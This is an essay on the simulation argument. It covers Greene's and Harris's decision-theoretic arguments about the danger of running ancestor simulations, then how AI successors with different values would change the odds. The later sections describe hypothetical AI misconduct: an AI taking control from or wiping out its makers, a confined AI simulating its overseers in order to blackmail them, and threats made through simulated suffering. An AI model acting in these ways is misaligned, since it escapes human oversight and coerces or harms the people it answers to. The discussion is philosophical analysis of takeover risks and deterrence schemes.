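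*Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, an essay from the technology ethics institute IEET, nonetheless concludes that if simulations are common, any given simulator is probably simulated. Both points can be correct. In the earlier example of 100 simulated worlds that each run 100 more, the odds that a simulator is simulated are still 100 to 1. Greene's argument requires only a substantial probability, so it survives this objection if simulators commonly let their simulated people simulate others.

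### Margaret's decision

Greene also found that the decision to simulate is unstable. He imagines Margaret, a computer scientist writing a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life with small variations. To keep simulations from nesting inside one another, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. In every other simulation, she lives out her natural life. The simulated Margarets can't tell that they are simulated, so they face the same decision as the original, with the same reasons for and against.

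Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, because in that case running it leads to her death. Not running it has a value of 0 either way. Whether she should run it depends on how she evaluates her options.

Under *evidential decision theory*, the value of an act depends on how well things are likely to go given that the person does it. If Margaret runs the program, the original Margaret presumably ran it too, and there are perhaps a million simulated Margarets for the one original. She is then almost certainly simulated and about to die, so the expected value is close to −1. If she doesn't run it, the original presumably didn't either, and nobody has simulated her. Under this theory, she should therefore not run it.

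*Causal decision theory* judges an act only by what it causes. Running the program can't make Margaret simulated, because she either already is or isn't. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she is, the expected value of running the program is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should run it. But once she is inclined to run it, she realizes that the original Margaret probably felt the same way and went ahead. Her probability of being simulated rises to, say, 90 percent, and the expected value falls to −0.8. She changes her mind, which suggests that the original did too. The danger then seems to disappear, and running the program looks attractive again.

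Greene thinks the causal decision theorists Arntzenius and Joyce would say their theory recommends neither option here. He agrees with other philosophers that running the program is intuitively irrational. If Margaret expects to refrain, for reasons the original would share, she can also infer that she isn't simulated. Greene tentatively applies both conclusions to humanity, arguing that we should believe we aren't simulated and should not run ancestor simulations.

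Margaret can draw these inferences because her simulators think exactly as she does, but ours might not think as we do. They might be reckless, or might not mind dying. Greene replies that this possibility only strengthens the case for refraining, because we could then no longer infer from our own caution that nobody simulated us. The reply is sound as advice about safety, but it weakens the case for proposition (2) because it relies on a real possibility that some civilizations simulate people despite the danger.

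### An argument for proposition (2)

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Harris argues that self-preservation makes proposition (2) highly probable. Base reality has finite computing power, so it can support only a limited number of layers of simulation, and some civilization's simulation would eventually exceed that limit. Even if a civilization doubts that its own simulation would overload the system, the people it simulates may run simulations of their own, and so on, until one does. Civilizations closer to base reality may also foresee this and protect themselves by shutting down any simulation that starts running its own simulations.

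Harris considers the objection that intelligent beings often ignore threats to their survival, as humans do with nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris replies that those threats are hard to address because each country does better by continuing regardless of what the others do, whereas anyone afraid of being shut down has a reason not to run simulations even if others do. Advanced civilizations have also survived for a long time, which suggests that they take such dangers seriously.

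A second objection is that future simulations may need so little computing power that nobody has to worry about overloading the computers that run them. Harris answers that a simulated civilization can discover only how much computing its own world seems to allow, which may be unrelated to how much its simulators have set aside for it. And however efficient simulations become, a finite computer can't support infinitely many layers of simulation.

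The worry about endless layers applies only to simulations whose inhabitants become able to simulate others. A simulation of the Cuban missile crisis that ends in November 1962 adds no further layers, and neither does a resurrection of everyone who died before 2000. Greene thinks a huge computer that proves theorems, or even simulates billions of blissful minds, is less dangerous than one that runs ancestor simulations, because its computing demands are limited and predictable. A simulated history that stops before its people can simulate anyone also has limited demands.

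### How small a risk would be enough

Let c be a civilization's credence that it is simulated, q the extra chance of shutdown if it is simulated and starts to simulate others, and b the benefit of simulating as a fraction of the value of its survival. Simulating is imprudent if

c × q > b.

Harris cites Bostrom's old figure of about 20 percent for the chance that we are simulated. If the benefit of simulating is worth a millionth of the civilization's survival, simulating is imprudent whenever q exceeds 0.000001 / 0.2, or five in a million. Few people would claim to know that q is smaller than that.

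But q includes only the danger that abstaining would avoid. Turchin and colleagues point out that a simulation also ends if anyone switches off a computer closer to base reality. If a world is ten simulations deep and each layer has an independent 1 percent chance of ending in a given century, the world has about a 10 percent chance of ending that century, whatever its inhabitants do. Saad suggests that simulators might shut down a world when its people create a superintelligence, which most civilizations would probably do before they ran any ancestor simulations.

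Abstaining from running simulations could even be more dangerous. Saad notes that a simulation run for research or entertainment is more likely to end once it stops being interesting, and some simulators might especially want to see what happens when a society starts simulating people. Nobody knows how these possibilities compare with the danger of using too much computing power, so q could be negative.

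Some people would also benefit more from a simulation than others. A widower might accept a 1 percent chance of death to see his wife again, and some mountaineers take comparable risks to reach a summit. If he had a 20 percent credence that he was simulated, he would run the simulation unless he thought q was above 5 percent. He would also be risking everybody else's life, so his neighbours would have a selfish reason to stop him. Fear of being shut down could therefore lead people who cared nothing for simulated people to support a ban, but the ban would be as hard to enforce as any other.

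Greene compares ancestor simulations with nuclear weapons and destructive nanobots. He says advanced civilizations either learn to keep such technologies out of reckless hands or destroy themselves, and in the second case proposition (1) is true. The comparison fails in base reality, where a civilization that can't control its simulators survives and may create an enormous number of simulated people.

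### Civilizations with nothing to fear

Nobody can shut down a civilization in base reality, and simulations can exist only if such a civilization starts one. Harris's argument therefore supports proposition (2) only if nearly all civilizations in base reality still fear being shut down. Harris limits the conclusion to beings who care about their survival and don't know whether they are simulated.

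A civilization in base reality might become confident that it was safe from shutdown. If running simulations would add 1 percentage point to a simulated civilization's chance of being shut down, and the benefit were worth a millionth as much as survival, simulating would be prudent once the civilization's credence in being simulated fell below one in 10,000. Harris points out that successfully running a simulation can itself be evidence of being in base reality, because some simulated civilizations would have failed or been shut down. Suppose a civilization starts with a 20 percent credence in being simulated and thinks that 99 percent of simulations end when their inhabitants start to simulate. If it runs a simulation and survives, its credence should fall to about 0.25 percent. (If it thinks that most simulators allow this, surviving is only weak evidence.) One illegal simulation could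 therefore make everyone else in that civilization less afraid to run the next.

Contact with other civilizations could also reassure a civilization that fears being shut down. Saad observes that if the universe were full of advanced civilizations, our continued existence would suggest that shutdown is hard to trigger, because one of them would probably have triggered it already. We lack this reassurance because we see no other civilizations, but a mature civilization would have it if it met neighbours with a long history of running simulations.

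Fear could also weaken itself. If every civilization abstained, nobody would be simulated, so a civilization that expected this might decide to start running simulations. Under evidential decision theory it should not, because a civilization that started for this reason should expect others to reason in the same way. Under causal decision theory, nearly all civilizations might abstain, but not quite all. With the values above, a civilization abstains as long as its chance of being simulated is more than one in 10,000. If a tenth of civilizations mature and each willing one runs a million simulations, the chance stays at that level even if only one mature civilization in a billion is willing. Nearly all the others would still have reason to be afraid, and proposition (2) would be true.

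This balance would last only if nearly every civilization weighed the danger the same way. If one mature civilization in 100,000 ignored the danger, half of all human-type observers would be simulated. The cautious civilizations would then have even more reason to abstain, but this would not reduce the number of simulations because they were already running none.

### What simulators could do instead

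The danger also depends on how simulators deal with people who become able to simulate others. They could cap a simulated civilization's computing power, as Bostrom suggests, and leave it alive. He adds that they could even end the civilization without ending the individuals in it, for example by moving them to another simulation. He infers that, unless base reality allows infinite computation, most civilizations may be simulated ones that never run genuine simulations of their own. If simulations are common, the main possibilities are:

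| What simulators do | Who mostly faces the decision to simulate | What happens to a simulated civilization that tries |
|---|---|---|
| Allow further simulations | Simulated civilizations | Nothing, until the computer reaches its limit |
| Limit simulated computers | Simulated civilizations | The attempt fails |
| End each run before its people can simulate | Unsimulated civilizations | No simulated civilization gets that far |
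| End each run when its people start to simulate | Simulated civilizations | It dies |

Abstaining clearly saves a civilization only in the last case. That case could arise from automatic limits on computing power or from research into whether civilizations choose to simulate. But historians interested in the twenty-first century would have the results they needed long before its people matured. Limiting the simulated computers at that point would not spoil the research, and stopping earlier would save computation. Greene also considers whether simulators would move everyone to a paradise when a run ended. He accepts that good evidence for this would change the decision, but for now he compares the idea to speculative theology.

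Fear of shutdown deters only agents who would lose something they value. Bostrom thinks the possibility of being simulated will plausibly affect what superintelligent AIs choose to do, but it need not make them cautious. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible in base reality and doesn't value survival for its own sake. If it is simulated, it probably can't make any real paperclips, so it loses almost nothing when the simulation ends. It can therefore ignore the danger and run any simulations that would help it if it were in base reality.

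## How the values of AI successors change the answer

Morality, law and fear can restrain a mature civilization only if they influence whoever controls its computers, which may not be the species that built them. An *AI successor* is an AI system, or a society of them, that comes to control most of a civilization's resources, with or without its makers' consent. Whether the civilization then simulates its past depends on what the successor values and how much freedom it leaves others.

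### Extinction with a successor

AI destroying humanity would not rule out ancestor simulations, because a mature civilization may consist entirely of AI systems. An AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably go on to develop the rest of technology without us, and could then simulate the people it had replaced. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, finds it hard to see how an AI without general intelligence could cause human extinction.

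Suppose that out of 100 civilizations at our level, 60 die out in wars or plagues and leave nothing behind, 30 are wiped out by an AI that goes on to mature, and ten survive and mature themselves. f_P is then 40 percent, not 10 percent. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom words proposition (1) as the extinction of the human species before it reaches a posthuman stage, which could be read as including the 30 civilizations wiped out by an AI. On that reading, proposition (1) could be true even if we are almost certainly simulated, because the AI successors could run as many ancestor simulations as anyone else.

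Replacement could also be gradual and voluntary. Saad imagines a future in which pollution and home-made pathogens make the physical world so dangerous that people move their minds into computers. Over a few centuries, the biological population falls to zero. The digital successors see this much as we see our descent from extinct species, as important history but not something to grieve over. Such successors might not want to bring back the dead but still be curious about them, just as people today dig up the bones of early humans without mourning them.

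A civilization that dies out without a successor will never simulate anyone, but others might still simulate its people. Turchin and colleagues suggest that aliens could reach Earth long after our extinction, find human DNA and recreate us, perhaps in a simulation. Aliens exploring the different courses evolution can take might also simulate humans without knowing about Earth. But Turchin and colleagues add that if our extinction is inevitable, other civilizations are probably fragile too, which would leave few to simulate anyone.

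### Who would decide, and why

The possible successors differ in who makes the decision as well as in what they want:

| What the AI does | Who decides whether to simulate | Main motives | Are the simulated people conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves free individuals with human wants | Each individual | Grief, curiosity, play | Probably, in at least some simulations |
| Enforces humane values | The AI, or whoever chose its values | Compassion, which could favour or oppose simulating | Only if its morality allows it |
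| Pursues a goal unrelated to people, but has a use for simulations | The AI | Prediction, experiments, threats | Only if conscious people serve its purpose better |
| Pursues a goal unrelated to people, and has no use for simulations | The AI | None | It simulates nobody |

### An AI that serves free individuals

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure*, consider an AI whose makers tell it to give every living human control of a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some people would use their territory for widespread cruelty. The same instruction would make ancestor simulations almost as certain, since at least a few of the eight billion owners would probably want to simulate the past. Roman Yampolskiy proposed making AI safe by giving every human a personal universe. Turchin and colleagues,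 including Yampolskiy, expect such universes to be full of simulations of human history.

Satisfying human wants also tends to require minds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* points out that a paperclip can last a long time once made, whereas good experiences require computation for as long as they continue. A civilization that exists to satisfy people will therefore keep running minds of some kind. Tomasik thinks that simulations run by our descendants are more likely to be conscious than those run by random aliens, because our descendants would tend to simulate minds close to their own.

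Many people who run simulations might not care whether the characters were conscious. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They accept factory farming because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, and they might give it up if growing meat from cells became more efficient. People running simulations might likewise use whichever characters took the least computation. Conscious people would then exist mainly in simulations whose owners specifically wanted them, such as a widower who wants his wife back. Among billions of free individuals, there would probably be enough of these owners to make the civilization willing to run simulations with conscious people.

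### An AI that enforces humane values

An AI that enforces humane values is the best hope for a reliable ban on ancestor simulations, because it would not need to persuade the last few people who want to run them. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with human values should try to become a singleton and use that position to prevent suffering, including that of simulated minds.

But a commenter on *Our Reality* lists three reasons a humane AI might simulate people. It might believe that existence is generally good despite moments of suffering. It might replay history to resurrect the dead and make up for their brief pain with an endless happy future. Or it might try to cure past suffering by creating many simulations in which any intense pain soon stops.

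The last idea depends on people being unable to tell which world they are in. Suppose a man is dying of plague in the fourteenth century, and a later AI runs a thousand simulations of him in which the pain stops after a minute. There are then 1,001 men with the same experience, 1,000 of whom will soon get relief, so from each man's perspective the chance of relief is about 99.9 percent. But the original suffers as long as before, and the simulations add a thousand minutes of agony. An AI that wanted to minimize total pain would reject the scheme, but one that cared about each sufferer's prospects might adopt it and run an enormous number of simulations.

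A humane AI might also run simulations because it doubts its own morality. Another commenter suggests that our simulators are trying to solve philosophy by seeing how other civilizations approach it. They might hide their own ideas from us in case those ideas are wrong but too attractive to abandon once found. The commenter allows that doing philosophy correctly may require having really suffered, and that this suffering could be justified if it prevented a greater disaster elsewhere. A careful AI would have a stronger motive to run such simulations than a careless one, because it would worry more about making a moral mistake on the scale of a galaxy.

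Even if every humane AI abstained, others might still run ancestor simulations. Turchin and colleagues offer an illustrative estimate that this abstention might lower the share of people who are simulated from 99.999 percent to 99.9 percent. The odds of being simulated would then fall from about 100,000 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1, which implies that humane AIs would otherwise have run 99 of every 100 simulations.

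### An AI that is indifferent to people

Sotala and Gloor think the reasons humans evolved empathy may not apply to a superintelligence. Concern for simulated people would not stop an AI without empathy from creating them, and it might find them useful. Besides predicting rivals, it could place simulated humans in various situations to study psychology and sociology, and then destroy them. It could replay the evolution of life on Earth. It could also mistreat simulated minds, or threaten to, to pressure another AI that cared about suffering.

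Some of these uses could begin early. Turchin and colleagues describe an AI whose makers still confine it. It simulates them so that they can't be sure whether they are the originals, and could then blackmail them. The researchers think this would take between ten and a few thousand simulations, far fewer than a large survey of possible rivals.

Whether the people in these simulations were conscious would depend on how much detail the AI needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that brains and ecosystems may be too complex to study with simple models, so an AI might have to simulate many of them in fine detail. But simulating a whole planet exactly would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so the AI would have to simplify something. If climate, geography and resources largely determine how a civilization ends up, rough models might give the AI all the information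 it wanted.

The AI would use whichever models, conscious or not, gave it the better answer for the same computation, because it would have no kindness to steer it away from conscious models or affection for people to steer it toward them. Threats might be an exception, because the threatened AI might refuse to give in unless it believed the victims could suffer.

An indifferent AI might also have no use for simulations. It might know that it would never meet other minds, or it might understand them well enough to predict them by theory alone. Some goals would give it a reason to avoid creating people. An AI built to minimize cancer, for example, might not want simulated people to have it either. If nearly all mature civilizations ended up under AIs like these, proposition (2) would be true without any ban, moral agreement or fear.

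It is hard to be confident that an AI would have no use for simulations. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects most of a paperclip maximizer's activity to be fairly mechanical once its factories are running, but it also expects the AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science, technology and strategy, including plans for a possible alien invasion. With even a tiny fraction of that computing power, the AI could simulate a great many people.

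### Why alignment cuts both ways

*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans value. If it succeeds, an AI successor will share the nostalgia and curiosity that make people want to simulate the past, and the compassion that makes them hesitate. An AI indifferent to people lacks all three, so it will run ancestor simulations only if they serve its goals.

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the trade-off with openly made-up scores for the suffering that each kind of AI might cause. Experiments and scientific simulations get 80 units under an uncontrolled AI and 60 under one inspired by human values, because human empathy might make them less cruel. But the human-inspired AI gets another 100 units for simulations that people value for their own sake, such as violent games with conscious monsters, and 15 more for sadists with access to computers. The uncontrolled AI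 has no entries for either. These scores measure suffering, not the number of people, so they can't be used to calculate f_sim. But they reflect a relevant judgement that humans seem more likely than AIs with random goals to want large numbers of conscious simulations.

Human values may also leave more computers available for personal projects such as ancestor simulations. Bostrom observes that we would much rather be certain of using one galaxy than have a 1 percent chance of using 100. A civilization satisfied with one galaxy has little reason to deny a historian the use of a few planets, whereas an AI with an insatiable goal would use those planets to pursue it.

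Knowing that an AI is aligned is not enough to predict whether it will simulate anyone. The same population, with the same mixture of curiosity and compassion, could produce opposite results under different political arrangements. A few eager people could run simulations if everyone may use their own computers as they like, but an AI that enforces what most people consider decent may stop them.

Partial success at alignment could produce simulations that nobody would have chosen. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a hypothetical AI designed to create vast numbers of happy simulated humans. The AI leaves out some detail to save computation, and the people it creates suffer from mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. An AI with random goals would rarely make this mistake, because it would have no goal that called for creating humans. If people had kept control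 of the AI, they could notice the problem and fix it. The danger may therefore be greatest when an AI's values are close to human ones but slightly wrong, and nobody can correct it. Whether the simulated people would count as human-type observers depends on how badly the simulation had gone wrong.

Sotala and Gloor give the example of people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned human values from the past might give such opinions too much weight. If it simulated history, it might prioritize historical accuracy over relieving pain.

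### Which successors would simulate the most people

In an online forum discussion, one participant expected civilizations that could run simulations to be wise enough not to interfere in them. Another doubted this, because the popularity of *The Sims* suggests that humans would interfere all the time. But the second participant added that the simulations humans ran for pleasure might hardly matter if unaligned AIs ran the vast majority of ancestor simulations as their own kind of historical research. Most simulated people would then see no interference in their world, just as we see none in ours.

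The first participant was uncomfortable with this because it made the absence of interference seem a matter of luck, but that doesn't make it less likely to be true. A better reason to doubt it is that humans might also run a great many simulations, especially if billions of people could each have their own.

A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that 50 percent of mature civilizations end up with indifferent AIs that run 100,000 ancestor simulations each. Another 20 percent have free individuals who run 1,000 per civilization, and the remaining 30 percent run none. The average number per mature civilization is

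0.5 × 100,000 + 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0 = 50,200.

The indifferent AIs run 99.6 percent of these simulations. If the free individuals ran twice as many, the average would rise only to 50,400. But if the indifferent AIs used non-conscious models instead, the average would fall to 200, and the free individuals would be responsible for every simulated person. In each case, the average depends mainly on the type of civilization that runs the most simulations with conscious people.

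If a tenth of civilizations mature and each mature civilization runs an average of 50,200 simulations, about 99.98 percent of human-type observers are simulated. With an average of 200, about 95 percent are. Simulated people are a minority only if the average is below ten. If indifferent AIs used only non-conscious models, that would require fewer than one mature civilization in 100 to leave its members free to run 1,000 simulations.

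The result for the indifferent AIs also depends on what they simulate. If each run covered only the 150 years before superintelligence, 100,000 runs would contain about as much life as 15,000 complete human histories. The average would then equal 7,700 complete histories, and it would be lower still if few of the simulated species resembled humans.

Nobody knows whether the indifferent AIs would use conscious people, but even a small chance that they would makes a large difference. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected average is

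0.1 × 50,200 + 0.9 × 200 = 5,200.

Indifferent AIs account for 5,000 of that. If the 10 percent was estimated on the assumption that we are not simulated, as Thomas recommends, someone who then supposes they are simulated should be about 96 percent confident that an indifferent AI is responsible.

### Saad's estimates for our own future

Saad assigned numbers to some of these possibilities in 2023. He defines running large simulations "on a large scale" as running at least thousands of them.

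| Possibility | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large simulations with conscious minds become feasible | About 60% | Nothing halts technological progress in the next century |
| We run them on a large scale without believing that they contain conscious minds | About 40% | They become feasible |
| We run them on a large scale intentionally | About 60% | They become feasible |
| Nobody runs them on a large scale | About 25% | They become feasible |
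| Humans universally enforce a ban (part of the 25%) | About 5% | They become feasible |
| We lose control to AI systems that choose not to run them (part of the 25%) | About 15% | They become feasible |

The 40, 60 and 25 percent add up to more than 100 percent because we could run some conscious simulations knowingly and others by mistake. People running the same simulation could also disagree about whether anyone in it was conscious. If there is a 25 percent chance that nobody runs conscious simulations, there is a 75 percent chance that somebody does. Multiplying this by the 60 percent chance that they become feasible gives about a 45 percent chance that somebody runs them, provided technological progress continues.

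Saad estimates a 15 percent chance that we lose control to AI systems that then choose not to simulate, which is about three times the chance he gives to a universal ban preventing these simulations. The chance that an AI would abstain once in control depends on how likely we are to lose control. It would be 50 percent if the chance of losing control were 30 percent, and 25 percent if that chance were 60 percent.

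The estimates are one philosopher's judgement about our own civilization, and they cover simulated workers and game characters as well as ancestors. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a later collection of expert forecasts, is also about our own future. It excludes digital minds that did not originate on Earth, partly because asking about them might lead participants to think about whether we are simulated. Neither work estimates how often other civilizations would abstain, which is what proposition (2) concerns.

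### AI systems that suspect they are simulated

An AI successor's values may not fully determine what it does, since it may suspect that it is simulated. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that this suspicion may affect its choices and may also matter for how we should create a superintelligence. He had earlier described a possibility he calls *anthropic capture*. As *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarizes it, an AI that has easily satisfied goals and thinks it may well be simulated might do whatever it expects its simulators to reward. Simulators could easily give such an AI everything it wanted, so it might act this way even if it was in base reality and had no simulators.

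How this affects ancestor simulations depends on what the AI thinks its simulators want. If it expects them to reward mercy, it may avoid running cruel simulations. If it expects them to be studying whether civilizations simulate their ancestors, it has no obvious way to tell which choice they would prefer. The 2026 paper notes Hanson's conclusion that people who might be simulated have some reason to plan less for the future, make themselves amusing to watch and worry less about other people. An AI that reasoned this way might be more willing to simulate people.

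*A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes to align AI systems by giving them a set of beliefs it calls Simulation Theology. The AI would believe that our world is a simulation whose purpose is the development of humanity, and that its own continued existence depends on protecting human flourishing. The idea comes from robotics, where engineers already train robots in simulated worlds before using them in the real one.

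A successor that kept this belief would have a strong reason not to replace its makers. But it might not oppose ancestor simulations, because it would think that its own creator had filled a simulation with suffering people for a good purpose, and it might follow that example. It might also examine the belief once it became superintelligent and find no good evidence for it.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a forum post, proposes that civilizations that succeed at alignment simulate young species building their first powerful AI. The plan is similar to the one Turchin and colleagues describe for deterring dangerous AIs. An unaligned AI that had just taken over a real planet would be uncertain whether it was in such a simulation. For most goals it might have, it would then have reason to spare its makers, because simulators might be watching. Compassionate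 civilizations would therefore have a reason to simulate people in our situation, to help real people elsewhere survive.

With the shares used above, 50 out of every 100 mature civilizations end up with indifferent AIs. If the 20 with free individuals adopt the plan, they need to run 4,950 simulated takeovers for the 50 real ones, or about 250 each, to make a newly dominant AI 99 percent confident that it is simulated. Only the simulated AI has to be fooled, so the humans around it could in principle be non-conscious models. But a superintelligence would probably study its makers closely. If it could tell that they weren't conscious, the simulators would have to include conscious people to keep it uncertain.
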